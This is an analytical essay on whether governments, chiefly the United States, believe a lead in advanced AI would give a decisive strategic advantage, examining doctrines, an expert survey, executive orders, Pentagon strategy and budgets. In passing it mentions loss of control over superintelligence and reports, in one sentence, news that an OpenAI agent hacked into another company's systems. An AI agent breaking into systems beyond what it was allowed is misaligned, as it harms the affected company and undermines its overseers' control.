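# Do States Believe That Advanced AI Confers a Decisive Strategic Advantage?

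## What the belief is, and how to tell whether a state holds it

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, including by defeating their nuclear retaliation. No state has one today, but some writers on artificial intelligence think that the first state to build a sufficiently advanced AI would acquire one. Whether governments share that view matters whether or not it is correct, because governments act on their beliefs about a weapon long before anyone finds out what it can do. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1976 that many conflicts come more from how leaders perceive their situation than from the situation itself. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, extend his point to AI. They argue that officials may rely on AI too much in fields where they see it as a war-winning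 weapon and too little in fields where they dismiss it.

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether a single project building machine intelligence could get so far ahead of the rest that it could take over the world. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at most intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) only has to match people across most of that work. Bostrom's question covers more than states, since the project might belong to a company, or the AI might end up serving only its own purposes.

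Writers on national security have since narrowed the idea. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put it bluntly in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*: "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage." Amadori and colleagues also describe two other views. The "extinction doctrine" holds that people will lose control of superintelligence and either die or lose all power. The "replacement doctrine" holds that AI will take over much human work and speed up science, but won't give any state a weapon that lets it prevail over all the others.

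### What would have to be true

The gap in capability must be large, and it must open fast. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that only a sudden leap would stop rivals from keeping up or interfering. If each improvement in AI brings a modest military gain, rivals with their own projects make the same gains a little later and stay near parity. Slow progress also lets them see where the leader is heading and respond with coercion or an attack.

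The gap must then last long enough for the leader to use it. The dominance doctrine holds that it will, because AI will do AI research. In this view, once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, human researchers stop being the bottleneck, and whoever has the best systems improves them fastest. Shortages of computing power or energy might slow this down, though AI could relieve them by designing better chips. As Amadori and colleagues describe the doctrine, even a small initial lead grows until nobody can catch up.

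Rapid growth in AI capability does not automatically widen the leader's proportional advantage. Suppose two states each double their AI capability every six months, and one is six months ahead. It has twice the other's capability today and will still have twice as much in five years. The leader pulls away only if its greater capability speeds up its growth by more than copying, hiring and theft speed up its rival's. Researchers at RAND, an American institute that does much of its work for the US government, have built a framework for judging when economic feedback turns a temporary lead into a lasting constraint on a rival. They warn against both overreacting to leads that will pass and missing the conditions under which an early advantage lasts.

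The next step is to turn the AI lead into military power. Advocates expect capabilities including new weapons of mass destruction, missile defences that can stop a nuclear salvo, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, vast drone swarms, and automated factories to build the hardware. Many of these are physical objects that a state has to test, build and deploy. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, Aschenbrenner says he thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but also that militaries without superintelligence would fall hopelessly behind "within a matter of years". If the lead lasts months and the weapons take years, the lead will end before the weapons are ready, unless it keeps growing in the meantime or automated industry makes production much faster.

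Even weapons that work may not make other states comply. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that AGI would probably give its developer military advantages, but is wary of "wonder weapons", single capabilities expected to decide a conflict by themselves, and of the assumption that military capability readily produces political results. The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but could not use it to dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

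The hardest condition to meet is escaping nuclear retaliation. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy attacks first. Both superpowers had one in the Cold War, so each could expect destruction if it attacked the other. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) treats this as central to why the two never entered total war. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker must do several things at once to escape retaliation. It must stop the victim from firing when the victim's sensors report incoming missiles, and it must track the victim's nuclear submarines in real time and destroy them all within minutes. Against China or Russia, it must also find mobile launchers that can disperse in a crisis. The Foundation for American Innovation, in an article with the same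 title, calls a truly successful strike of this kind nearly impossible, because no attacker knows where all the launchers and submarines are or has missiles fast and precise enough to destroy them.

Eliminating 90 per cent of a rival's nuclear warheads would not be enough either. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might well win an all-out war with China, and that the prospect of losing one major city still deters it. An AI advantage would have to bring the number of surviving warheads close to zero, and the leader would have to trust an untested estimate that it could.

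Advocates also assume, often with little discussion, that whoever builds advanced AI will keep control of it. This assumption separates the dominance doctrine from the extinction doctrine, which largely shares its expectations about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become. A government can therefore believe that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful and still see no advantage in building it first.

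### AI as a general-purpose technology

The main alternative treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Such a technology's effect on national power depends more on how widely people adopt it than on who invents it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applied this idea to AI in *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Electricity's military uses ranged from revolutionary ones, such as radio and radar, to incremental ones, such as replacing burning fuses with electrical detonators.

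Much then depends on how easily others can copy an invention and whether the inventor understands what it is for. The French invented exploding shells, but the British adopted them faster and used them better. Britain invented the aircraft carrier when it led the world in battleships, and its navy saw the carrier as a platform for planes that would spot targets for the battleships. The United States and Japan realized that it was a floating airfield, and within a generation the battleship was no longer the dominant warship.

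CNAS acknowledged that some leads last. Other countries took decades to match American stealth aircraft and satellite-guided weapons, partly because stealth is a discrete technology with no civilian use. AI falls somewhere between these technologies and ones that spread quickly. Few have the large amounts of specialised hardware needed to train a leading model, but the finished model is software that many can copy and run.

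The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has done much to develop this argument about diffusion. In *Engines of Power* (2023), he and Allan Dafoe studied the military consequences of electricity, and they expect AI's effects on armed forces to be broad, slow to arrive and most beneficial to states with a strong industrial base in the technology. Katzke and Futerman draw on that work when they concede that other states could probably keep rough military parity if AI spreads gradually through economies, as the inventions of the Industrial Revolution did. OpenAI similarly argues in a paper on international security that general-purpose advances and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have.

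The analogy is weaker for more advanced AI. CNAS was writing in 2018 about narrow AI, a tool that organisations must learn to use, and electricity likewise spread only as fast as people could rewire factories. An AI that writes the software, redesigns the organisation and does the work of the staff might spread much faster, because it would replace the people who would otherwise have had to learn to use it. History is therefore a good guide to how people adopt tools, but a poorer one to how such a system would spread.

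Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS in August 2026, offers a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI arrives. In his account, building AGI would not automatically lead to geopolitical dominance. A state could gain a great deal of power in many ways that involve no disarming strike and fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage. One is economic growth, if the feedback that RAND describes takes hold. Another is other countries' dependence on its AI. An official who answered the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggested that the decisive contest may be over whose models become the default infrastructure for other countries' governments and armies.

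### Three beliefs behind one word

A government may believe that AI is important in the way that energy is important. It may believe that AI improves armed forces incrementally, in ways that rivals can match or counter in time. Or it may believe that a lead in AI is decisive. A government that thinks a lead is decisive also thinks AI is important, so it is easy to mistake evidence that a government thinks AI is important for evidence that it thinks a lead is decisive.

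Official language does not help. Here are three invented sentences of the kind that ministries produce:

- "We will secure our nation's dominance in AI, so that our workers build the industries of this century."
- "AI will give our commanders decision dominance over any adversary."
- "The nation that achieves dominance in AI will set the terms for all others, and we intend to be that nation."

The sentence about workers expresses only the belief that AI is important. The one about commanders describes faster and better staff work, which is an incremental improvement. Only the sentence about setting terms comes close to claiming that a lead is decisive, and even there the speaker might have technical standards and trade in mind. If a news report shortened any of them to "we will dominate in AI", readers could not tell which belief the speaker held. Real statements are no clearer. *Code, Command,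 and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) opens with lines from the presidents of Russia, China and the United States, and someone with any of the three beliefs could have made Donald Trump's pledge to do "whatever it takes to lead the world" in AI.

### What official evidence can show

Speeches show what a leader wants an audience to think and occasionally, in an unscripted answer, what the leader thinks. Voters like to hear about winning. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, a poll of 2,000 Americans, 72 per cent rated the importance of US leadership in AI at least six out of ten, and 37 per cent rated it ten. Investors like to hear that the state supports the industry. A leader may also exaggerate to discourage rivals.

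Doctrine and published strategies are better evidence of what a state has settled on, since officials use them to organise, train and argue for money. But committees write these documents, so each ministry gets its paragraph, and words like "dominance" stay in because everyone involved can accept them. Documents from one government can also give different impressions of what it believes. For example, the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of an official economic report, leaves the implications of AGI largely outside its scope.

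Budgets reveal priorities that a strategy document can leave vague, because money spent on one programme is unavailable for others. Mishra and colleagues report an estimate that military spending on AI worldwide doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023, with $38.8 billion expected by 2028. This spending is growing rapidly, but in 2023 it was only roughly 0.4 per cent of all military spending, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put at about $2.4 trillion. States that expected AI to settle every future conflict would surely spend more.

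The figure is weak evidence for any such conclusion, though. It depends on whether analysts count a whole drone or only the software inside it, and governments keep their secret programmes out of public accounts. Private companies also pay for most of the work on frontier models, the most capable current AI models, and defence budgets don't include that money.

Procurement shows what equipment forces will have, how much of it and when, but it lags behind belief. Equipment that arrives this year reflects what officials believed when they ordered it, and slow purchasing can look like disbelief. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, respondents blamed outdated procurement in roughly a quarter of their written answers about obstacles to military AI. One respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

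### Five tests of belief

A state's actions, when they require sacrifice, are better evidence of what it believes than its words. Each of the five tests below concerns something a government ought to do if it believes in a decisive advantage, and has less reason to do if it holds a weaker belief. A government could also do any of these things for other reasons.

*Does the state fund or control frontier development itself?* A government that expected one project to gain a decisive advantage over all the others would be unlikely to leave it to a company's shareholders. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, notes that the ability to develop new models, and the insight into their strengths and weaknesses, currently reside mainly in the leading laboratories. Almost 70 per cent of respondents in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* expect those laboratories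 to be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035. Public ownership, or public funding comparable to private investment, would be a real departure. But the motive could also be industrial policy, since governments subsidise steel and aircraft without expecting a decisive advantage from either. The test can also miss a government that holds the belief but sees no need to pay for what private investors are already financing.

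*Does it deny rivals the inputs even when doing so harms its own interests?* Withholding chips, the machines that make them, and skilled people is weak evidence of the belief unless the state accepts lost exports, retaliation or quarrels with allies as a result. Even then, a state may withhold advanced chips to keep an ordinary military edge, as it would withhold jet engines, or to have something to trade away later. A useful check is whether it lifts the controls when the rival offers a good deal in return, since a state that thought the chips decisive would refuse.

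*Does it move money out of forces that AI would make obsolete?* If AI is going to find submarines, a new class of submarine meant to serve for decades is a poor purchase. Few governments like cutting such programmes, so cuts would be strong evidence. But cuts can have other causes, since cheap drones already give armies a reason to buy fewer tanks, whatever they think about superintelligence, and a treasury may simply be short of money. A lack of cuts is harder to interpret. A state may hold the belief and still fund these forces, because a service built around a weapon is likely to be the last to give it up. The British admirals who saw the carrier as the battleship's assistant cared about sea power.

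*Does it prepare for a rival getting there first?* If a lead is decisive, coming second is a catastrophe, and a state that believed this would plan for it by spying on foreign laboratories, dispersing its nuclear forces and studying how to sabotage a project abroad. Katzke and Futerman reason that a nuclear-armed state that feared coming second might even consider a limited attack on its rival's data centres and chip plants. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants debated how US security would suffer if China reached AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI amounted to a durable first-mover advantage, which suggests they took the idea seriously but had not made up their minds. The competing explanation for such preparations is routine caution. Defence ministries plan for many things they think unlikely, and a state would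 protect its nuclear command links from hackers in any case.

*Does the state treat capability limits as a first-order question?* Use limits restrict what AI may do, such as launch nuclear weapons, while capability limits restrict how powerful an AI anyone may build. A government that regards AI as useful equipment can negotiate use limits without caring about capability limits. A government that believes AI confers a decisive strategic advantage has to care about capability limits, whether it hopes to bind a rival or refuses to be bound, and would put the matter before its head of government. Doing so doesn't prove that a government holds the belief, however. A government that feared losing control of AI would do the same even if it thought no one could exploit a lead, and a laggard might do so simply because it wanted the leader to slow down.

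Some of these tests give stronger evidence than others. States adopt subsidies and export controls for many reasons, so passing the first two tests is weak evidence of the belief. Giving up prized forces and preparing for defeat in the race are rarer and require more sacrifice. If a state did both while also funding its own frontier project, its behavior would be difficult to explain by industrial policy or habit.

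### What American officials answered

A simpler method is to ask officials, and the most useful attempt so far is a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran it with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Of the 350 people invited, 111 completed the questionnaire between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Among those 111, 87 per cent were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals. None of the published findings comes from a direct question about whether a lead in AI would be decisive, so the evidence has to come from answers to related questions.

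Respondents' median forecast was 2032 for AGI and 2038 for superintelligence, although twenty of them said superintelligence would never come. The dominance doctrine starts from the expectation that powerful AI will arrive soon, but the results show little of the rest of the doctrine. Asked where AI offers the military most, 73 per cent chose cyber defence and network resilience and 61 per cent chose intelligence analysis and threat assessment. Asked how AI will reshape conflict, 32 per cent were unsure, 23 per cent expected new great-power conflict, 19 per cent expected more frequent regional wars and 15 per cent expected no significant change. Only 10 per cent would give priority to AI that is both general in purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly the kind that a believer in the doctrine would race to build. One respondent's comment closely resembles Ding's argument: "Whichever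 military has the highest learning rate will outperform others."

The 42 people who took the nuclear part of the survey feared an accidental war more than a rival able to disarm the United States. When they ranked the dangers, most put mistaken AI recommendations and human over-reliance on machines under time pressure in their top three. Although 76 per cent expected AI to affect deterrence or strategic stability, "affect" could mean many things.

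These results lean towards the belief that AI improves forces by degrees, with a good deal of uncertainty. They come from a convenience sample, recruited through professional networks and referrals, which probably contains a larger share of people worried about AI than the government as a whole. The survey also closed just before news broke that an OpenAI agent had hacked into another company's systems, so the responses don't reflect it (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The views of individual officials, many of them retired, are also not the policy of a state. Several respondents thought their institutions lagged behind them, and one complained that the US national security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI".

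## The United States: doctrine and leaders' statements

Since October 2024, two American presidents have signed major orders on AI and national security, and the Pentagon has issued its own AI strategy. The measures that officials ordered mostly fit the belief that AI improves armed forces gradually. The later documents repeatedly use words such as "race", "dominance" and "decisive", which on their own suggest a stronger belief that the country leading in AI will prevail over its rivals.

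### From the Biden memorandum to the AI Action Plan

In October 2024, Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). He told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the most capable models under safeguards, and to protect the chips and laboratories behind them. He warned that without "responsible speed" the United States risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". A country can regain lost ground, so the phrase fits the incremental belief. Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, presented the memorandum in a speech that focused on adoption. He feared that the United States might have the best models and still lose the advantage to a rival that deployed its own faster. This is close to Jeffrey Ding's argument about diffusion.

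Ben Buchanan, Biden's White House adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that AGI would bring profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities, and that American security depended on staying ahead. He did not claim that those capabilities would defeat another state's nuclear deterrent.

The official proposal closest to the stronger belief came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel outside the executive branch that advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, but Congress did not create the programme. The original Manhattan Project was a secret government effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany could, so the commission presumably thought that coming second would be a disaster. The measures it proposed were more ordinary: long-term contracts for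 AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority for them in the queue for defence supplies. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, argued at the time that countries which exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the balance of power, which is a weaker claim than the comparison with the bomb suggests.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI when he returned to office, and on 23 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14179. The order, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. Its stated purposes are human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, which a government could cite for any industry it considered important.

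The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in international diplomacy and security. The plan's introduction says the United States is in a race for global dominance, and that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. An ecosystem consists of customers, chips, software and trained people, and a country can have the largest one while its rivals have substantial ones of their own. The introduction also compares AI to the space race. The United States won that race in 1969, but the Soviet Union remained a nuclear-armed superpower for another two decades.

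Two later orders use stronger words. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme, with an order that describes the country as being in a "race for global technology dominance" (text in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*). He also compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its task is to train AI on federal scientific data to speed up researchers' discoveries. In December he signed Executive Order 14365, directed against state laws on AI. According to its first sentence, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), leadership in AI will promote American "dominance across many domains". It is unusual for an official text to present dominance as a result of leading in AI. But the order is concerned with whether states such as California may regulate software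 companies, and it does not describe how such dominance would come about.

### The Pentagon's memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, signed the six-page Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. It is the most combative of the American documents. Hegseth calls the spread of AI through warfare a race, orders the department to become an "AI-first" force and tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Under the heading "Speed Wins", he writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

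In AI research, alignment means making a system pursue what its developers intend. If Hegseth meant it in that sense, he was telling officers to accept models that sometimes behave in unintended ways. But the memorandum does not define the word, and the surrounding sentences are about cycle times and adoption rates, so he may partly have meant agreement between offices. In either sense, the ranking does not show that he expects a decisive lead. A commander who thinks of AI as good equipment might sensibly tolerate some faults to get it sooner, as armies have done with new aircraft. Tolerating faults is much harder to defend in a system powerful enough to overwhelm every other state, because they could be catastrophic for its owner as well. Someone who held the dominance doctrine might still accept that danger for fear that China would build such a system first.

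Hegseth expects AI to "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". American officers are taught that the nature of war stays the same while its character changes with each generation's weapons, so his wording puts AI in the same category as the tank and the aircraft carrier. He also expects the AI race to last "for the foreseeable future", whereas the dominance doctrine describes a race with a finish. He wants the force to push out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", which assumes that the enemy will keep adapting.

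He calls "cycle time and adoption rates" decisive and tells the department to "weaponize learning speed", which recalls the survey respondent's comment about learning rates. He also wants the department to use the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. By then, other subscribers, possibly including some in Beijing, will have had access for up to a month. If the department expected the model itself to win a war, it would want access before the public and would probably try to prevent a public release.

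The memorandum's practical core is a set of seven "Pace-Setting Projects":

- Swarm Forge brings elite units and technology companies together to test new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.
- Ender's Foundry speeds up simulations, so that the force stays ahead of opponents who also have AI.
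- Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence about an enemy into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant is supposed to replace fixed deterrent postures with "dynamic pressure" whose results commanders can interpret.
- GenAI.mil gives commercial models to the department's three million military and civilian staff.
- Enterprise Agents produces a method for automating office work.

Each project has a single leader who reports progress every month, and each was due to give users a first demonstration within six months. Project Grant touches on deterrence, but none of the published descriptions mentions finding submarines or disabling a rival's nuclear command, and none of the projects involves building a frontier model. Hegseth intends to obtain computing power by drawing on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies are investing. He also requires AI contracts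 to permit "any lawful use", which soon led to a dispute between the department and Anthropic.

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, read the strategy as making AI a central pillar of national power. Writing in a personal capacity at the National Defense University, they expect competition to depend less on single weapons than on connected systems of industry, finance, data and defence. They think armies will increasingly make better decisions than their opponents by controlling the information and options that AI presents to commanders. That would greatly change how armies work, and a rival could make the same change.

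This evidence does not include a classified annex, whose initiatives Hegseth also ordered the department to accelerate. An effort aimed at another state's nuclear forces would belong there, not in a memorandum for general circulation.

### The defense strategy two weeks later

The Pentagon publishes a National Defense Strategy roughly every four years to set priorities for the whole force, and it released the latest on 23 January 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy 'barely mentions technology'* (2026), the 34-page public version uses the word "technology" once, in a sentence about adopting advances such as AI to strengthen the defence industry. The 2022 strategy referred to technology in some form more than 70 times, and the 2018 strategy more than 20 times.

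Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at CNAS, told the outlet that AI appears in the new strategy "for factories, not warfighting". She thinks the United States is making a losing bet that it can out-produce China instead of out-thinking it. She also recalls that the 2018 and 2022 strategies treated AI as only one of several emerging technologies behind American military dominance, along with hypersonic weapons, quantum technology, directed energy and biotechnology.

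Word counts are a crude measure, and Hegseth may have seen no need to repeat the separate AI strategy he had issued two weeks earlier. But that would better explain a short discussion of AI than a single mention in connection with factories. The defence strategy is supposed to settle what the force is for and what it buys first. Its four priorities are defending the homeland, deterring China, getting allies to carry more of the burden and rebuilding the defence industry. It mentions Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, three times. An official who expected AI to decide the contest with China within a few years would surely have mentioned it under deterring China.

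### NSPM-11 and the "decisive and enduring" advantage

Trump replaced NSM-25 with NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed of adoption. The opening section of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) promises to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries".

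This sentence comes closer than any other in American doctrine to the term "decisive strategic advantage". "Decisive" suggests an advantage that settles the matter, "enduring" suggests that nobody will catch up, and "any and all adversaries" includes Russia and China. If Trump's advisers held the stronger belief, they would express it in roughly these words.

The rest of the memorandum suggests otherwise. Trump promises an advantage in AI "through these efforts", which are buying models faster, securing supply chains, hiring experts and training troops. Such measures could make an army considerably better, but they could not deprive Russia of its submarines. An advantage *in* AI is also less than dominance over other states *by means of* AI. The opening sentence describes AI only as "among the most transformative technologies" in the history of American national security. The memorandum also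 adopts a legal definition of AI that covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, including a program that forecasts demand for spare parts. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

The Pentagon has also long used the words "enduring" and "decisive". "Building enduring advantages" was one of three main approaches in the Biden administration's 2022 defense strategy. For about a decade, US Army doctrine used "decisive action" for the ordinary mix of attack, defense and stabilization.

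Some of the memorandum's instructions resemble preparation for a rival's breakthrough. Trump tells the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI. He also wants a plan for high-security computing centres able to run "next-generation AI systems operating at scale", and help for companies in protecting their models, including from distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. These steps would make sense whether the government fears losing a decisive race or wants to keep an ordinary technical edge. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may clarify which motive is behind them.

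The memorandum puts more emphasis on control than Hegseth did in January. Agencies must ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and must prioritize research that makes it so. Trump defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct what a system does. Much of this concern is about suppliers. Contracts must prevent any company from switching off or altering a system that troops depend on.

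### The reaction to models that find software flaws

By the spring of 2026, frontier models could find serious flaws in widely used software, which gave officials an actual AI capability with obvious military value to respond to. On 2 June, three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) puts protecting the government's military and civilian networks first. The order (Federal Register, 2026) gives the committee responsible for national security systems 30 days to prioritise defending those systems. It also promises to enhance "global AI dominance".

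The order's treatment of the companies is better evidence of what the government believes. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the government asks for about a month's access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the two June documents, describes the framework for assessing the models' cyber capabilities as voluntary.

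Faced with software that could help an attacker break into a great many systems, the US government chose to patch its own networks and ask companies for early access to the models. If it had regarded these models as a decisive weapon, it would have had reason to classify them, take control of them or forbid their sale. Instead, it shortened the delay it was asking companies to accept. The order shows that officials take the danger seriously, and a month is enough time to fix important flaws before others find them, or to use those flaws against someone else. But early access is valuable only because others will soon have the same capability, so the order treats the advantage as temporary.

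### The renaming of AI as "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The order defines super intelligence as whatever existing law defines as artificial intelligence, so the new term covers the same systems, including the spare-parts program. The order does not announce that the United States has built, or intends to build, superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

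Trump seems to have made the change because he dislikes the word "artificial". He complained about it in a speech in July 2025, calling the technology "genius" and saying it needed a new name. At the United Nations in September 2026, he argued that "artificial" made it sound fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. The heads or senior executives of six technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also signed the order.

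The president's change of terminology had very little other effect. Stanciuc notes that old rules, contracts and grants are exempt, although the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress to consider. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found that the new term alters no existing regulation and marks no technical milestone. But the president and his staff suggested that it would commit the government to accelerating the technology against America's adversaries. In November the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, and its head, Cameron Stanley, said its mission was "decisive military superiority across every domain". The same announcement, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026), assured suppliers that existing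 programmes would continue without interruption. The largest is the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps commanders direct a battle.

Use of the new term is inconsistent. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that both terms appeared on several departments' websites, even though Trump had used "the enemy" to describe people who still say "artificial intelligence". California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for a frontier model that had reached, or nearly reached, superintelligence in the usual sense.

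American policy on superintelligence has become harder to interpret. Before September 2026, if an official wrote about winning the race to superintelligence, that would have been fairly good evidence that they held the strong belief. The same words may now refer to a chatbot for army clerks. Proposals for limits are also harder to interpret, because Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, and the federal government no longer mean the same thing by the word.

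Trump made one remark about the new name that touches on capability. On 4 December 2026, he said "Sometimes it might be too super" and added that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". The remark is weak evidence, but it expresses concern about the technology itself rather than about who has it.

### What leaders have said about winning

Trump usually talks about AI as a contest between economies. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, he called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. He also welcomed it, saying that companies could now get similar results for less money. A president who thought that the leader in AI would dominate the world would be unlikely to welcome a rival catching up. At the launch of the AI Action Plan that July, he declared that America had started the AI race and was going to win it, but he did not describe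 what would happen to the loser.

Vice President JD Vance has gone further than any other senior leader in expressing the fear that coming second in AI means subjection. His best-known speech on the subject, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, was about industrial policy. He said that building power plants and chip factories would win the AI future, and that hand-wringing about safety would not. But in May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he did not know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI. The answer was unscripted, and he may have been thinking of dependence on Chinese systems more than of military defeat. Still, it applies the logic of the dominance doctrine to a question about limiting AI.

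David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued almost the opposite in August 2025. He wrote that predictions of a rapid leap to superintelligence had proved wrong. The leading model was supposed to improve itself and leave the others behind, but he said the best models performed at similar levels and their makers kept overtaking one another. This directly contradicts the mechanism that is supposed to make a small lead permanent. Sacks also wanted the United States to win, but for him winning largely meant that the rest of the world would run on American chips and models. Later progress may have weakened his evidence, but when he wrote he was one of the people most responsible for the Action Plan.

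Hegseth's public statements resemble his memorandum. In December 2025 he launched GenAI.mil, a website where staff could use a commercial chatbot for research and paperwork. He said at the launch that the future of American warfare had arrived and was "spelled AI".

Vance and Sacks served in the same White House but gave incompatible accounts of the value of a lead in AI, so there may be no single American belief about it.

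### Two readings of "dominance"

One interpretation is that American leaders mean what they say. Two administrations have said that the United States must stay ahead in AI, and the current one promises a decisive and enduring advantage. Its vice president has doubted that the country could safely pause AI development, and its defence secretary is willing to accept more risk in order to move faster. On this view, the government's practical projects are what it can do now, while private companies build the advanced AI that would provide the advantage.

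Alternatively, the administration may use "dominance" for anything it wants to be good at. In 2025 Trump signed orders on restoring "maritime dominance" and unleashing "drone dominance", and he set up a National Energy Dominance Council. Nobody takes "maritime dominance" to mean the ability to overpower every nuclear state. According to Fetaverse's digest of Trump's executive orders, nearly all of them use the same framing, including one on space. The digest also quotes Executive Order 14177, which set up a council of science advisers and calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Trump repeated that phrase in his foreword to the AI Action Plan, but in the original order it referred to quantum computing and biotechnology as well as AI.

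This second reading explains the vocabulary better. If officials use the same word for oil, ships and drones, its use in a document about AI is almost no evidence of what they expect from AI in particular. This reading also explains why modest instructions so often follow the strong words. It does not explain Vance's answer to Douthat or the commission's call for a Manhattan Project, neither of which is a habit of speech. Both are better evidence of the strong belief than any number of references to dominance, but Vance was speaking in an interview and Congress did not take the commission's advice.

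Washington may expect a decisive advantage without saying so in public documents. A government that expected to be able to disarm its rivals would have good reason to keep quiet, since announcing it might provoke the attack on its data centres that Katzke and Futerman describe. Two of the main documents also have classified annexes. The public record supports the conclusion that Washington considers AI very important and expects it to improve the armed forces a great deal, but has not adopted the view that a lead would be decisive.

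Congress has treated the matter as unsettled. In the defense authorization act for 2026, it ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must examine where AI is heading, including the prospect of AGI, assess what rivals are doing, and propose how the department should adopt and control systems more advanced than today's. Its report is due at the end of January 2027.

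## The United States: budgets, procurement and chip controls

In April 2026, three months after Hegseth issued his AI strategy, the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027. The $1.5 trillion often reported in the news includes defence spending by other departments, most of it on nuclear warheads. About $1.1 trillion of the Pentagon's request was for the regular annual budget. The other $350 billion was mandatory funding, which the administration hoped to get through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. Almost all the new money for AI and drones was in the mandatory part.

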